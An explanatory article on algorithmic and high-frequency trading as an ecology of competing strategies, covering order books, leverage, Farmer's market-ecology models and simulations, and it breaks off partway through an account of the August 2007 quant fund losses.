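# Algorithmic and high-frequency trading as an ecology of competing automated strategies

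## What is algorithmic trading, and why compare it to an ecology?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. Banks, pension funds, hedge funds and specialist trading firms use such programs to trade shares, government bonds, currencies and futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now). Algorithms traded 92% of US stock volume in 2019, according to figures collected in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), a study of very brief price jumps. Nearly all the people who traded the other 8% also sent their orders through a computer.

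The best-known participants are high-frequency traders (HFTs), firms or programs that trade very often and very fast, hold small positions, and usually end the day with almost none. *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, notes that the term has no precise legal definition in the United States. *Quantitative Trading Fact and Fiction* (2026), by the lawyers Xie, Zhang and Li, reports that China's stock exchanges count an account as high-frequency once it reaches 300 order submissions and cancellations in one second, or 20,000 in one day. Loose definitions probably explain part of the wide range in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, which puts HFTs at anywhere from 26% to 61% of US stock volume between 2006 and 2018.

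Trading programs compete for the same profits, mostly by using the same public prices, and each program's orders change the prices that the others use. Some researchers describe a market as an ecology because of this mutual dependence.

### One order in an order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices, according to the survey *Limit Order Books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). A limit order names the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody on the other side meets that price, the order waits in the book until someone does or the trader cancels it. A market order trades immediately with the best-priced offers in the book. The best bid is the highest price at which anyone is waiting to buy, the best ask is the lowest price at which anyone is waiting to sell, and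 the spread is the gap between them. Depth is the quantity waiting at each price.

In an example from Gould and colleagues, the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $1.53. Buyers are waiting for two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and several at $1.48 (a lot is the smallest amount the market trades). Someone then sells four lots at once. Two sell at $1.50, which uses up every buyer at that price, one sells at $1.49 and one at $1.48. The seller receives an average price of $1.4925, the best bid drops from $1.50 to $1.48, and the spread widens from three cents to five.

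The order lowered the price even though nobody learned anything new about the asset, and that change is the order's price impact. The next trader to look at the market finds the lower price, and so does every program that buys or sells in response to falling prices.

A seller can set a minimum price, but that has drawbacks too. Suppose the same trader offers four lots with a limit of $1.50. Two lots sell, and the other two stay in the book as a visible offer at $1.50. The midpoint between the best bid and best ask ends at $1.495, lower than the $1.505 after the unrestricted sale, and the trader still has two lots to sell.

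If twenty lots had been waiting at $1.50, the four-lot sale would not have moved the best bid. *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* states that a market order moves the price less when more orders are waiting at each price. Traders call a market with plenty of waiting orders liquid. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and it can change at any moment because traders can cancel their waiting orders.

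Price impact, the amount that an order of a given size moves the price, varies over time. Liberty Street Economics (2025), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates it for US government bonds by comparing each minute's price change with that minute's net buying (trades that buyers started minus trades that sellers started). For the ten-year note, the estimate peaked around 17 March 2020, during the first pandemic panic; around 16 March 2023, the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed; and around 9 April 2025, days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs. An order therefore moves the price most when prices are already swinging, so people who have to sell at those times get a worse price.

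### What the main strategies live on

A fund that wants to sell a million shares cannot sensibly use one market order, because the order would use up the best bids and fill the rest at lower prices, as the four-lot seller's did. Instead, the fund uses an execution program, which splits the order into small pieces and sells them over hours or days. A common rule ties the program's pace to market activity. *Optimal Signal Extraction from Order Flow* (2025) writes the rule as *Q* = *ηV*, where *Q* is the quantity the program trades, *V* is the market's volume and *η* is a fixed fraction. With *η* at 9%, the program sells nine contracts for every hundred traded. The program makes no trading profit, but it reduces its owner's price impact. Faster programs profit from its long run of orders in one direction. Volume also rises in a panic, so a program that follows volume and ignores price sells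 fastest at the worst moment. An execution program set to 9% was involved in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

Market makers offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. In the example above, a market maker who buys one lot at $1.50 and sells it at $1.53 earns three cents. Before order books spread, a handful of large dealers did this, and everyone else had to accept their prices or not trade. Gould and colleagues compare these dealers to ticket touts. Market makers profit from other traders' impatience, but they risk accumulating unwanted stock that falls in value and trading with customers who know more than they do. Software limits both risks by keeping positions small and cancelling offers quickly. This is prudent for each firm, but depth can vanish when others need it. Some markets have no rule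 against this. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues point out in *The Flash Crash* that no trader has a market-making duty in the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or a near equivalent, where it is expensive. Cross-market arbitrage does this with close substitutes on different markets, such as the E-mini future and the exchange-traded fund SPY, which both follow the S&P 500. If the future becomes cheap relative to the fund, a program buys the future and sells the fund until the gap closes. These programs profit from price gaps between markets, and closing those gaps carries selling pressure from one market into the other.

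One variant depends almost entirely on speed. When news moves a price, some market makers' old offers remain in the book for a few thousandths of a second, and the fastest program takes them before their owners can cancel. Kirilenko and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this "stale quote sniping" in the E-mini: in the days before the Flash Crash, when HFTs were net buyers in one second, the price rose in the next. About half of the HFTs' volume on those days came from taking waiting offers. Some of their income therefore comes at the expense of slower market makers, so the common picture of HFTs as market makers with better computers is at best half right.

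Statistical arbitrage relies on a price relationship that usually holds, so it is less certain than cross-market arbitrage, where the relationship almost has to hold. In pairs trading, its simplest form, a program tracks two shares that tend to move together, such as those of two oil companies. When one runs ahead, the program sells it, buys the other and waits for the gap to close. Because the two positions are the same size, the effects of a rise or fall in the whole market roughly cancel out. The gap may widen for weeks before it closes, or it may never close because the two companies have grown apart.

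Trend followers make the opposite bet. They buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, and they profit from price moves that take time to play out, either because investors react slowly to news or because other trend followers are pushing the price the same way. So when a price falls, some programs buy and others sell, and which side wins depends on how much money each has behind it.

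### Borrowed shares and borrowed money

Pairs trading requires the trader to sell shares they may not own. To do this, the trader sells short, borrowing the shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. The short seller gains if the price falls and loses if it rises, with no upper limit on the loss.

Leverage is a trader's total positions divided by their own capital, and higher leverage magnifies both gains and losses. Lenders and brokers protect themselves by requiring a deposit, called margin. When losses reduce this deposit, they issue a margin call, a demand for more cash or other security. A trader who cannot meet the call has to cut their positions. Regulators also set minimum deposits. According to Xie and colleagues, China's securities regulator raised the minimum margin ratio for private funds that trade with borrowed shares from 100% to 120% in July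 2024.

Leverage helps explain much of what has gone wrong in automated markets. A fund with $10 million of its own capital and $50 million of positions has a leverage of 5. If prices fall 4%, the fund loses $2 million. It then has $48 million of positions on $8 million of capital, so its leverage has risen to 6 without any trading. To return to 5, it must sell $8 million of its holdings. In general, a fund with positions *A* and leverage *L* must sell *A* × *r* × (*L* − 1) to restore its leverage after prices fall by a fraction *r*. An investor with no borrowed money has *L* = 1 and does not need to sell anything. At a leverage of 10, a 4% fall on the same $50 million of positions requires a sale of $18 million.

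That formula leaves out price impact, so it understates the problem. Each sale pushes the price down, which causes a further loss and a further sale. Other funds with the same holdings also take the loss, whatever their leverage. Likewise, a rising price forces short sellers to buy, which raises it further. In *How market ecology, leverage and network dynamics explain market malfunction*, a talk at the Bank of Canada, Farmer (2021) called leverage "inherently destabilizing" for this reason.

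### How software took over

The change happened gradually over about four decades. In the 1970s the New York Stock Exchange introduced a system that routed small orders electronically, while people still did the trading. In the 1980s and 1990s, as *AI Trading* (2026) recounts, statistical arbitrage spread widely and firms began to run matched positions by rule. The first electronic order book for US government bonds opened in 1996. Its designers meant it for brokers who typed in their clients' orders by hand, according to the consultancy Coalition Greenwich's *The evolution of the U.S. Treasury CLOB*; firms that trade their own money by software came later. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched the E-mini as an electronic contract in 1997. In a later study of eight futures markets by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, livestock was the only market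 where automation accounted for less than 70% of trades, Gizmodo reported. Automation came later to India, where algorithms made 54% of share trades on the National Stock Exchange in the 2025 financial year, up from less than half two years earlier, according to data cited by Outlook Business' *Algos Have Rewritten the Script for Trading in India*.

Algorithmic trading has mostly been good for ordinary investors on ordinary days. The *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, found that it had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions but that, according to some studies, certain types of algorithm may make periods of stress worse. Any theory of algorithmic trading has to account for both findings, and studying programs one at a time may not be enough to do that.

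### The ecological comparison, and the record behind it

The market ecology hypothesis, which Farmer proposed in 2002, treats each trading strategy as a species, the money invested in it as its population, and the pricing errors it exploits as its food. Profits and losses shift money between strategies, so each strategy's returns depend on how much money is in all the others. This interaction can make prices unstable even without news.

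Farmer and colleagues have since built the idea into a formal model, but in 2021 Farmer still called it a hypothesis that regulators had the data to test. Researchers who study individual trades have also adopted a looser version of the language. Kirilenko and colleagues, for example, refer to the "ecosystem" of the E-mini.

Outside biology, trading offers an unusually good record of what happens when many automated optimizers compete. An optimizer here is a program, or a firm using one, that adjusts its behaviour to raise a score. In trading the score is money, so it is fairly clear who did well. But a program can earn a steady profit while making the market more fragile for everyone, and its accounts won't include that harm. Strategies also spread, because any firm can buy the price histories that reveal a profitable pattern. Other firms can therefore often find the same pattern, and their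 imitation reduces what the original strategy earns. There are few other records this long for studying how AI agents might behave in competition, though markets differ from other settings in ways that limit the comparison.

Failures in markets are also documented, because they involve large sums and regulated firms. The CFTC and the SEC jointly investigated the Flash Crash and published their account within months. The CFTC also uses Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty program sent out a large number of mistaken orders in August 2012, as a case study in why automated decisions need human oversight (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

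Some of the evidence covers individual accounts. Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's record of every E-mini transaction during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May 2010, which identified the account on each side. More than 15,000 accounts traded, and the researchers sorted them by behaviour alone. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, finish those days with an average net position of no more than 5% of its own volume, and stay close to that position minute by minute. They labelled the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders. On the three days before the crash on 6 May, an average of about 15 of these accounts were active, and they made up 34% of all volume. Another 189 intermediaries made up 10%, and more than 6,000 small accounts together made up less than 1%.

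The researchers chose the cutoffs themselves, although a machine-learning method without preset cutoffs gave broadly similar results in a related paper that Kirilenko co-wrote. A more serious gap is that the data include only completed trades, not cancelled orders or any program's code, so researchers can only infer why an account acted as it did.

Even so, it is far better than the usual evidence. For example, when Chinese share prices fell in July 2026, small investors blamed algorithmic funds. A committee of the fund industry's association replied that many of those funds had been net buyers on the worst days. Xie and colleagues note that the committee got its information from leading brokers and the fund managers themselves.

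## How do populations of trading strategies grow, shrink and destabilize prices?

The money behind each kind of trader changes a lot over years, but it barely changes in the four days covered by the exchange records that Kirilenko and colleagues used. A profitable strategy attracts more money, its orders get bigger, and at some size they start to move prices against it. Farmer encountered this problem while working at Prediction Company, where computers made every trading decision without human intervention.

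### Farmer's equations for trading capital

Farmer's *Market force, ecology, and evolution* went through several drafts from 1994 and appeared in a journal in 2002. It starts from a rule for how trading moves prices. For small orders, the percentage change in price over one period is about equal to net buying (all buying minus all selling) divided by the market's liquidity, which Farmer measures as the order size that would multiply the price by about 2.7. If net buying is 1% of the liquidity figure, the price rises by about 1%.

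This rule let Farmer split a strategy's profit into the parts that come from each of the other strategies. A strategy makes money from traders who buy after it has bought, because their orders raise the price of what it already holds. It loses money to traders who hold the same position at the same time, because they have mostly finished buying and will eventually sell. The profit that strategy *j* gets from strategy *i* is proportional to *ρ*(1) − *ρ*(0), where *ρ*(1) is the correlation between *i*'s position and the position *j* held one period earlier, and *ρ*(0) is the correlation between their positions in the same period.

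Two traders with identical strategies have a *ρ*(0) of exactly 1, and their *ρ*(1) is always lower unless neither of them ever trades, so each costs the other money. This is the simplest form of crowding. It affects trend followers too, although many people believe that they gain when others follow the same trend. A trend follower can gain from a slower trend follower, however. In Farmer's calculation, the most profitable way to exploit a program that measures trends over some period is to measure them over half that period. This gives firms a reason to speed up even when there is no news.

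A strategy's own size also limits it. The profit it takes from others grows in proportion to its capital, but the cost of its price impact grows with the square of its capital. As capital grows, total profit therefore rises to a peak and then falls. Farmer compares the capital at the peak to an animal population's carrying capacity, the largest number its habitat can support.

Suppose a share reliably rises 1% on a particular day. One trader who understands price impact buys ahead of the rise and stops where the profit is greatest, which leaves half of the pattern, 0.5%. If *N* traders find the same pattern and each maximizes their own profit, 1/(*N* + 1) of it remains. (The paper gives 1/*N*, but its formula for each trader's capital leads to 1/(*N* + 1), which also fits the one-trader case.) Ten traders would leave about 0.09% and together earn about a third of what the single trader earned.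 They would earn more if they agreed to trade less, and Farmer compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Traders who ignore their own impact do worse still, because they reinvest until the profit is gone. Farmer could not say which behaviour is closer to reality, since even the best traders struggle to estimate impact and can easily misjudge the right amount to trade by a factor of two.

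Farmer then let profits feed back into capital. For two strategies with capital *A* and *B*, and leaving out money that arrives for reasons other than profit, the growth of the first is:

*dA*/*dt* = *A* × (*m* − *pA* + *qB*)

Here *m* is income from outside the market, such as dividends, *p* is the cost of the strategy's own crowding, and *q* is its gain from each dollar in the other strategy (a loss if *q* is negative). This is a Lotka–Volterra equation, which biologists use to model animals that compete or eat each other. Such populations can cycle. When rabbits are plentiful, foxes multiply until they have eaten most of the rabbits, then the foxes starve and the rabbits recover.

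Trading strategies can survive over the long run only if money comes in from outside. As a group, traders who use market orders lose money to market makers, so without dividends or new money their capital would shrink to nothing. Farmer compares speculators to animals, and people who trade for purposes other than profit, such as raising cash to spend, to plants.

### Adaptive markets and a fading signal

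Under the efficient markets hypothesis, prices reflect all information rationally and at once. If that were exactly true, nobody could profit from research, and nobody would do the research that makes prices accurate. Lo (2004), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, offered a less formal answer to this problem than Farmer's. Investors adapt to changing conditions through simple rules of thumb, and competition and selection decide which rules survive. In this view, overconfidence and overreaction look like habits formed in one environment and carried into another. A market can also be more efficient at some times than at others. Lo called the framework qualitative, and it has no equation for how fast money moves.

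In Lo's account, investors change their behaviour, whereas in Farmer's, strategies stay fixed and only the money behind them changes. Heuristic switching, which Brock and Hommes modelled in the 1990s, is a precise version of Lo's idea. Traders choose among a few simple rules and move towards whichever has recently been most profitable. The 2024 review *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* describes a version by Lux and Marchesi in which investors switch between value investing and trend following.

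Real data on the growth and decline of a strategy are rare, because firms keep them secret. *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, a review Farmer and Spyros Skouras wrote for a UK government Foresight project in 2011 and published in a journal version in 2013, includes the record of a pairs-trading model at Prediction Company. The model predicted how about 1,000 stocks would move over the next two weeks relative to their industries. The correlation between its predictions and the actual moves fell from roughly 15% in 1975 to roughly 5% in 1998. The firm developed the model on data from 1991 to 1998 and acquired the older data afterwards. Models usually perform best on the data used to design them, which would favor the later years, so this bias cannot explain the decline.

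Farmer and Skouras also explain where pairs traders' profits come from. A mutual fund with target weights for its holdings has to sell shares that have risen and buy shares that have fallen, which pushes the first group back down and the second back up. Pairs traders profit by making the same trades earlier. More rebalancing raises their returns, while more pairs trading gives the funds worse prices, so the relationship is one of predator and prey. Only a handful of funds traded this way in 1990. Farmer and Skouras estimate that thousands did in 2007, when many of them lost money at once. The timing is consistent with competition having weakened the signal, though one firm's private series is not enough to prove it. The decline also took more than two decades, during which people made enormous profits.

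A second Prediction Company signal became usable in 1983, when a change in disclosure rules made the necessary information public. Over the following decade, its correlation with later price moves rose to about 5%. Farmer and Skouras suspect that other investors had begun to trade on the information, but clumsily, and that their mistakes created the signal.

The Foresight review also gives an example from much faster trading. A program detects more orders waiting to buy than to sell, predicts that the price will rise, and buys at the best ask. This uses up some of the few offers to sell, so the imbalance gets worse and the spread widens. More programs of the same type would not correct this. The wider spread attracts market makers, whose offers refill the book, and the market recovers as long as this continues.

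### A market with three strategies

Farmer's 2002 equations treat *p* and *q* as constants, so an extra dollar in a strategy always has the same effect on another strategy's return. *How market ecology explains market malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2021) drops that assumption and simulates a market with one stock, one bond and three strategies. A single large fund represents everyone who uses a given strategy.

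Value investors estimate what the stock is worth from its past dividends, buy when the price is below the estimate and sell short when it is above. Trend followers trade only on the change between the last two prices. Noise traders represent non-professionals who do not follow the market closely. They multiply the value investors' estimate by a random factor that drifts away from 1 and takes years to come back. Value investors can build positions of up to eight times their capital, while trend followers and noise traders are limited to roughly one times theirs.

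Each simulated day goes as follows:

1. The stock's dividend changes slightly, mostly at random.
2. Each fund works out how much stock it would want at any given price, which depends on its strategy and its wealth.
3. The program searches for the price at which the three demands add up to the fixed number of shares. Economists call this market clearing.
4. Each fund's wealth changes with its return: *W*(*t* + 1) = (1 + *f* × return) × *W*(*t*).

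The number *f* is the reinvestment rate. At *f* = 1, a fund keeps its gains and losses, so a fund with $100 million and a 2% return grows to $102 million. At *f* = 3, it grows to $106 million because outsiders see the good result and add money, and a 2% loss would shrink it to $94 million. Scholl and colleagues take 3 as an upper limit, based on a study in which established funds that earned 25% in a year received new money worth another 50%. In runs with *f* = 5, one of the funds almost always went bankrupt.

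To measure how returns depend on wealth, the researchers turned off reinvestment and topped up the funds every day to keep each strategy's share of total wealth constant. They repeated this for many different wealth shares. Each strategy generally earned its highest return when it was scarce, so the market has strong density dependence. Volatility, the typical size of price swings, rose with the trend followers' share of wealth.

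The three strategies earn equal returns at one point, where noise traders have about 43% of the money, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. Each earns 2.05% a year there, against 2% for buying and holding the stock. The average run moves towards this equilibrium from most starting points. The coexistence of the three is not surprising, however, because Scholl and colleagues chose the parameters partly so that each strategy would be profitable somewhere.

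### The community matrix

Ecologists use a community matrix to describe how each species' population affects the growth of every other. In the market version, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in strategy *i*'s average return per unit increase in strategy *j*'s wealth share. Scholl and colleagues estimated the matrix near the equilibrium by shifting the wealth slightly and rerunning the simulation.

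| Return of | More money in noise trading | More money in value investing | More money in trend following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.89% | +0.89% | +0.82% |
| Value investors | +26.6% | −10.6% | +22.4% |
| Trend followers | +11.1% | +15.2% | −19.3% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, measures crowding, the effect of a strategy's own growth on its return. If the entries are read as yearly rates, a rise of five percentage points in the trend followers' share of the money would cut their return by almost one percentage point, close to half of the 2.05% they earn at equilibrium. The same rise for noise traders, who mostly ignore prices, would cut theirs by about 0.04 points.

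All the other entries are positive, so each strategy gains when either of the others grows. Biologists call this mutualism. At the equilibrium no strategy earns an unusual return, but if one grows too large, it distorts the price and the other two can profit from the distortion.

These relationships depend on how the money is divided. When noise traders have 26% of it, value investors 55% and trend followers 19%, more money in trend following lowers value investors' returns (−1.89%), while more money in value investing raises trend followers' returns (+6.87%). Trend followers have become predators of value investors, though neither has changed its trading rule. So a strategy may be predatory in one market or period and not in another, and a regulator who bans it for what it did in one period could be removing a strategy that would be useful in the next.

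Ecologists also rank species by trophic level, their height in the food chain. Grass is at level 1, zebras, which eat grass, are at 2, and lions, which eat zebras, are at 3. An animal with a mixed diet is one level above the average level of its food. Scholl and colleagues worked out each strategy's "diet" by removing the other strategies one at a time and recording how much its return fell. At the equilibrium, noise traders are at level 1, value investors at 2 and trend followers at 3. This ranking does not hold in much of the model. With 80% of the money in trend following, for example, value investors profit from noise traders, trend followers profit from value investors, and noise traders profit from the price swings that trend followers cause.

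The 2021 paper concludes that simple Lotka–Volterra equations describe this market poorly because the entries vary so much with wealth. Whether money in real markets cycles between strategies, as fox and rabbit populations do, remains an open question, though there are some hints that it might. In *Market Ecology, Pareto Wealth Distribution and Leptokurtic Returns in Microscopic Simulation* (2000), a group of investors gets rich by luck, and its orders grow until they move prices against it. It then loses its money, and another group takes its place. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites work by Lux that explains patterns in the S&P 500 by trend followers and contrarians preying on each other. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) presents a model in which a predatory trading agent and the price settle into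 a permanent cycle without outside shocks. However, this cycle comes from one agent's interaction with the price, not from money moving between strategies.

### Why it can take 400 years to recognize a better strategy

To move money to better strategies, investors would need to identify them, which is hard because returns are noisy. A common measure is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average yearly return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Many people first subtract the interest on a safe asset, but the 2021 paper does not. At the equilibrium, noise traders have a Sharpe ratio of 0.50, trend followers 0.44 and value investors 0.31.

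If one strategy's Sharpe ratio exceeds another's by Δ*S*, its expected lead grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows with the square root of time. After *t* years the expected lead is therefore Δ*S* × √*t* standard deviations. An investor who wants a lead of *s* standard deviations before concluding that the strategy is better has to wait (*s*/Δ*S*)² years.

Scholl and colleagues consider a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, compared with roughly 0.5 for the S&P 500. Confirming at two standard deviations (about 95% confidence) that the strategy outperforms the index would take (2/0.1)² = 400 years.

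The formula assumes that returns follow a bell curve and that the market never changes. Real markets have more extreme days, which lengthen the wait. But the formula ignores how closely the two strategies' returns move together. If both hold mostly the same shares, much of the luck cancels out and it becomes clear sooner which is better. The usual threshold means little when someone picks the best of many strategies. Among 20 worthless strategies, the chance that at least one looks good at two standard deviations is better than one in three, however long their records are.

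The speed of selection also depends heavily on the size of the advantage. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good by professional standards, it takes four years to tell its record from luck. The Foresight review doubles that to eight, because whoever finds the pattern in past data must then convince investors with live results. At a Sharpe ratio of 10, the same formula gives about two weeks. Farmer and Skouras note that computer strategies tend to have high Sharpe ratios and so evolve faster than others. The 400-year figure therefore applies to investment funds with slightly different styles. Selection can be quick among high-frequency traders, whose profits are much steadier, and a firm can learn within weeks that a rival has caught up.

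Money also takes time to move, even after people know where it should go. Farmer estimated that a fund that earns 25% a year and only reinvests its profits needs about 30 years to grow from $1 million to $1 billion. If outside investment helps the fund double every year, it needs about 10 years.

### How drifting wealth makes prices volatile

When investors cannot tell skill from luck, where they put their money depends largely on luck. Scholl and colleagues started simulations with wealth divided randomly among strategies and ran each for 200 simulated years. Many ended more than 20% away from the equilibrium. They also varied the reinvestment rate from 0.1 to 3, and wealth approached the equilibrium only slightly faster at the high end. It approached more slowly when they made the noise traders more erratic. The obstacle therefore seems to be the noise in returns rather than how fast money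 follows them.

Volatility in this market changes sharply with the division of wealth. It is low and nearly constant for most divisions, and the market spends most of its time there, but it is high when trend followers have a lot of money and value investors have little. A typical 200-year run that began at the equilibrium entered this high-volatility region several times, producing a burst of volatility each time. The worst bursts came when value investors had just suffered a sudden large loss while trend followers were still rich. Value investors normally steady the price, but they are also the only fund that can borrow heavily, so they can lose their money fastest.

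A linear regression on 50,397 days of one such run, using only the wealth of each strategy as input, accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing, the gap between the price and the stock's true value. More money in trend following raised both, and more money in value investing lowered both.

These figures come from a formula fitted to the same simulated run it describes. Little besides wealth and dividends could drive the price in that simulation, so wealth was likely to explain some of its movement. Fifty thousand days is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the division of wealth changes so slowly that neighbouring days are nearly identical. The result makes it reasonable to look for the same link in real markets, but there is no reason to expect an R² of 0.79 there. Farmer has proposed that regulators track the wealth behind each strategy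 as a warning system.

*An Inherent Instability of Efficient Markets* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2013) presents a model in which successful strategies gain influence over the price, as in Farmer's, and this gradually removes every predictable price change. The market is then perfectly balanced but extremely sensitive, and small disturbances set off large price moves. In the three-strategy model of Scholl and colleagues, the market is calm at the balanced point and becomes unstable far from it. If they are right, a regulator should worry when one strategy has grown too big, but if Patzelt and Pawelzik are right, a market may be fragile even when none has. Both models produce the clusters of large price moves seen in real markets, so those clusters don't show which model is right.

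### New strategies

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer chose the three strategies in their model by hand, and the model cannot produce new ones. At the Bank of Canada in 2021, the economist Jim MacGee asked in *Discussion* why nobody enters the market with a new strategy to exploit mispricing if the mispricing is predictable. Entry might cost more than it would earn, but the model cannot show this. MacGee's broader objection was that people, unlike organisms in nature, look ahead. A fund that expects a new rule or a rush of competitors can change its behaviour beforehand, and policy makers need to know how it will do so.

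Farmer listed similar differences between markets and biology in 2002. Traders can combine any two strategies, while animals of different species cannot breed. Traders can also invent strategies deliberately, which is probably much faster than random mutation. Biology has no counterpart to prices, which almost everyone can see almost immediately.

In the appendix of the 2021 paper, the researchers tested the effect of a newcomer by adding a fourth fund that used the Kelly criterion, a rule for betting the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes its long-run growth. The fund usually survived for a long time, but sometimes a long rise in the price led it to expect high growth and borrow heavily, and a sudden fall then bankrupted it. The market became less stable with the fund in it. One example can't show that new strategies generally destabilize markets, and the paper leaves that question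 open.

*Towards Evology* (Vie, Scholl, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2022) models American share funds using real financial data. A sequel with the same title (Vié and Farmer, 2023) expands the model to 21 stocks and adds index funds, international funds and households. A user can now insert a small fund with any strategy and see how it performs while the others react to its trades. Ordinary tests on past prices leave out that reaction.

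The only strategy Vié and Farmer report puts everything into Apple shares. Their model still has no hedge funds or market makers, its share prices run into the thousands of dollars, and it does not yet reproduce past prices. They count it as a success that volatility in the model rises when prices fall, as in real markets, but the correlation they report is −0.005, practically zero.

*FinEvo* (2026) models a population of trading strategies in which the traders can be simple rules, trained neural networks or large language models that adjust to what they see. Strategies that do well gain a larger share of the population, while random experimentation and outside shocks keep others in it. The model includes a term for innovation, but the list of strategies is fixed, so "innovation" here means that traders try another strategy on the list.

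Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, models what happens as disciplined trading gets cheaper. Traders are either disciplined or impulsive, meaning they follow emotion or rules of thumb. A disciplined trader gains *b* × (the share of impulsive traders) by profiting from their mistakes. An impulsive trader gains *d* × (the share of disciplined traders) because they keep prices sensible. Each type also pays its own costs. If the two are otherwise equal, the disciplined share settles at (*b* − extra cost of discipline)/(*b* + *d*).

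With *b* = 1, *d* = 0.6 and an extra cost of 0.4 for discipline, disciplined traders make up 37.5% of the population. If AI removed that extra cost, their share would rise to 62.5%. Impulsive traders would disappear only if discipline cost at least 0.6 less than impulse. Cheap, capable trading software therefore need not drive out bad traders, as long as those traders benefit from its presence.

The result reverses if the two types harm each other, which Zhang thinks could happen when many traders use similar data and models. The same 37.5% can then become a tipping point, above which disciplined traders take over the market and below which impulsive traders do. The three-strategy model suggests that the effect of one strategy on another can change sign in this way, since more money in trend following helped value investors at the equilibrium but hurt them once they dominated. Zhang assumes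 the signs of *b* and *d* rather than estimating them from data.

### The missing field studies

Estimating how trading strategies affect one another requires records of who traded with whom. Scholl and colleagues know of only two empirical studies of market ecology, the Flash Crash paper by Kirilenko and colleagues and a long-term study of investors by Musciotto and others. Without traders' identities, they write, a researcher is like an ecologist who sees one animal eat another but cannot tell what kind of animals they are.

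Musciotto, Piilo and Mantegna (2021), in *High-frequency trading and networked markets*, examined three sets of records from two trading venues, the earliest from 2004 to 2006. They report that high-frequency trading changed the traditional mix of participants, and that the time scales on which market members interact now span more than eight orders of magnitude, roughly the range from a thousandth of a second to a day. The 2021 model has only one price a day, so it cannot represent how fast and slow programs interact within a day.

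Data that identify accounts still don't identify strategies, because one firm may run dozens of programs through a single account or spread one program over several. The Foresight review reports that firms resist disclosure because a competitor could reconstruct a strategy from its trades even if a code replaced the firm's name. Regulators could learn more than academics, but in 2011 they could need months to identify the legal entity behind one suspicious trade.

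## Why did similar funds all lose money at once in August 2007?

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds suddenly lost money, and newspapers soon reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month. Hedge funds are private investment funds that can borrow heavily and sell short. Nearly all the funds that lost money were quantitative funds, or "quants", which use computer models to pick shares. Most were market-neutral: like pairs traders, they owned some shares and had sold short an equal value of others. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, when the heavy losses began.

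*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) recounts earlier trouble in credit markets, where two Bear Stearns funds collapsed in June. In July the hedge fund Sowood lost more than half its value, and its rival Citadel bought its portfolio. The quants held ordinary listed shares, yet a Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a bell curve, even one such day has a probability of practically zero, so the risk models must have badly underestimated the size of a normal day's move.

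### A stand-in for the funds' books

Khandani and Lo, both at MIT, had no access to the funds' positions, their borrowing or their trades. Lo, who had proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis, also worked for a quantitative investment firm, but the two used no inside information. They took a simple strategy that Lo had studied in 1990 and calculated what it would have earned each day on several thousand US shares. It buys yesterday's losers and sells short yesterday's winners:

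*w*ᵢ = −(*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ)/*N*

Here *w*ᵢ is the position in share *i*, *R*ᵢ is that share's return yesterday, *R*ₘ is the average return of all the shares yesterday, and *N* is the number of shares. A negative *w*ᵢ is a short sale.

Suppose four shares returned +2%, +1%, −1% and −2% yesterday, an average of zero. For every $100 of shares it owns, the portfolio has $67 in the worst performer and $33 in the next worst, and it is short $67 of the best performer and $33 of the second best. If the two losers each gain 0.3% today and the two winners each lose 0.3%, the portfolio makes 30 cents on each side, or 60 cents in all. If the losers instead fall another 0.3% and the winners rise another 0.3%, it loses 60 cents.

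The strategy earns money much as a market maker does. A stock often falls because someone wants to sell quickly, and the strategy buys it and profits when the price recovers. It loses money when the same seller keeps selling for days, so a sudden loss across thousands of stocks suggests that someone is selling off a large portfolio.

Khandani and Lo call the strategy unleveraged when $100 of capital supports $100 of owned shares and $100 of short sales, even though total positions are twice the capital. When the ratio of positions to capital is 8:1, the same positions require $25 of capital, and every gain and loss is four times as large relative to capital.

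The strategy's profits had been shrinking for years. The table gives its average daily return and the leverage a fund would have needed to match the strategy's 1998 return.

| Year | Average daily return | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 9.0 |

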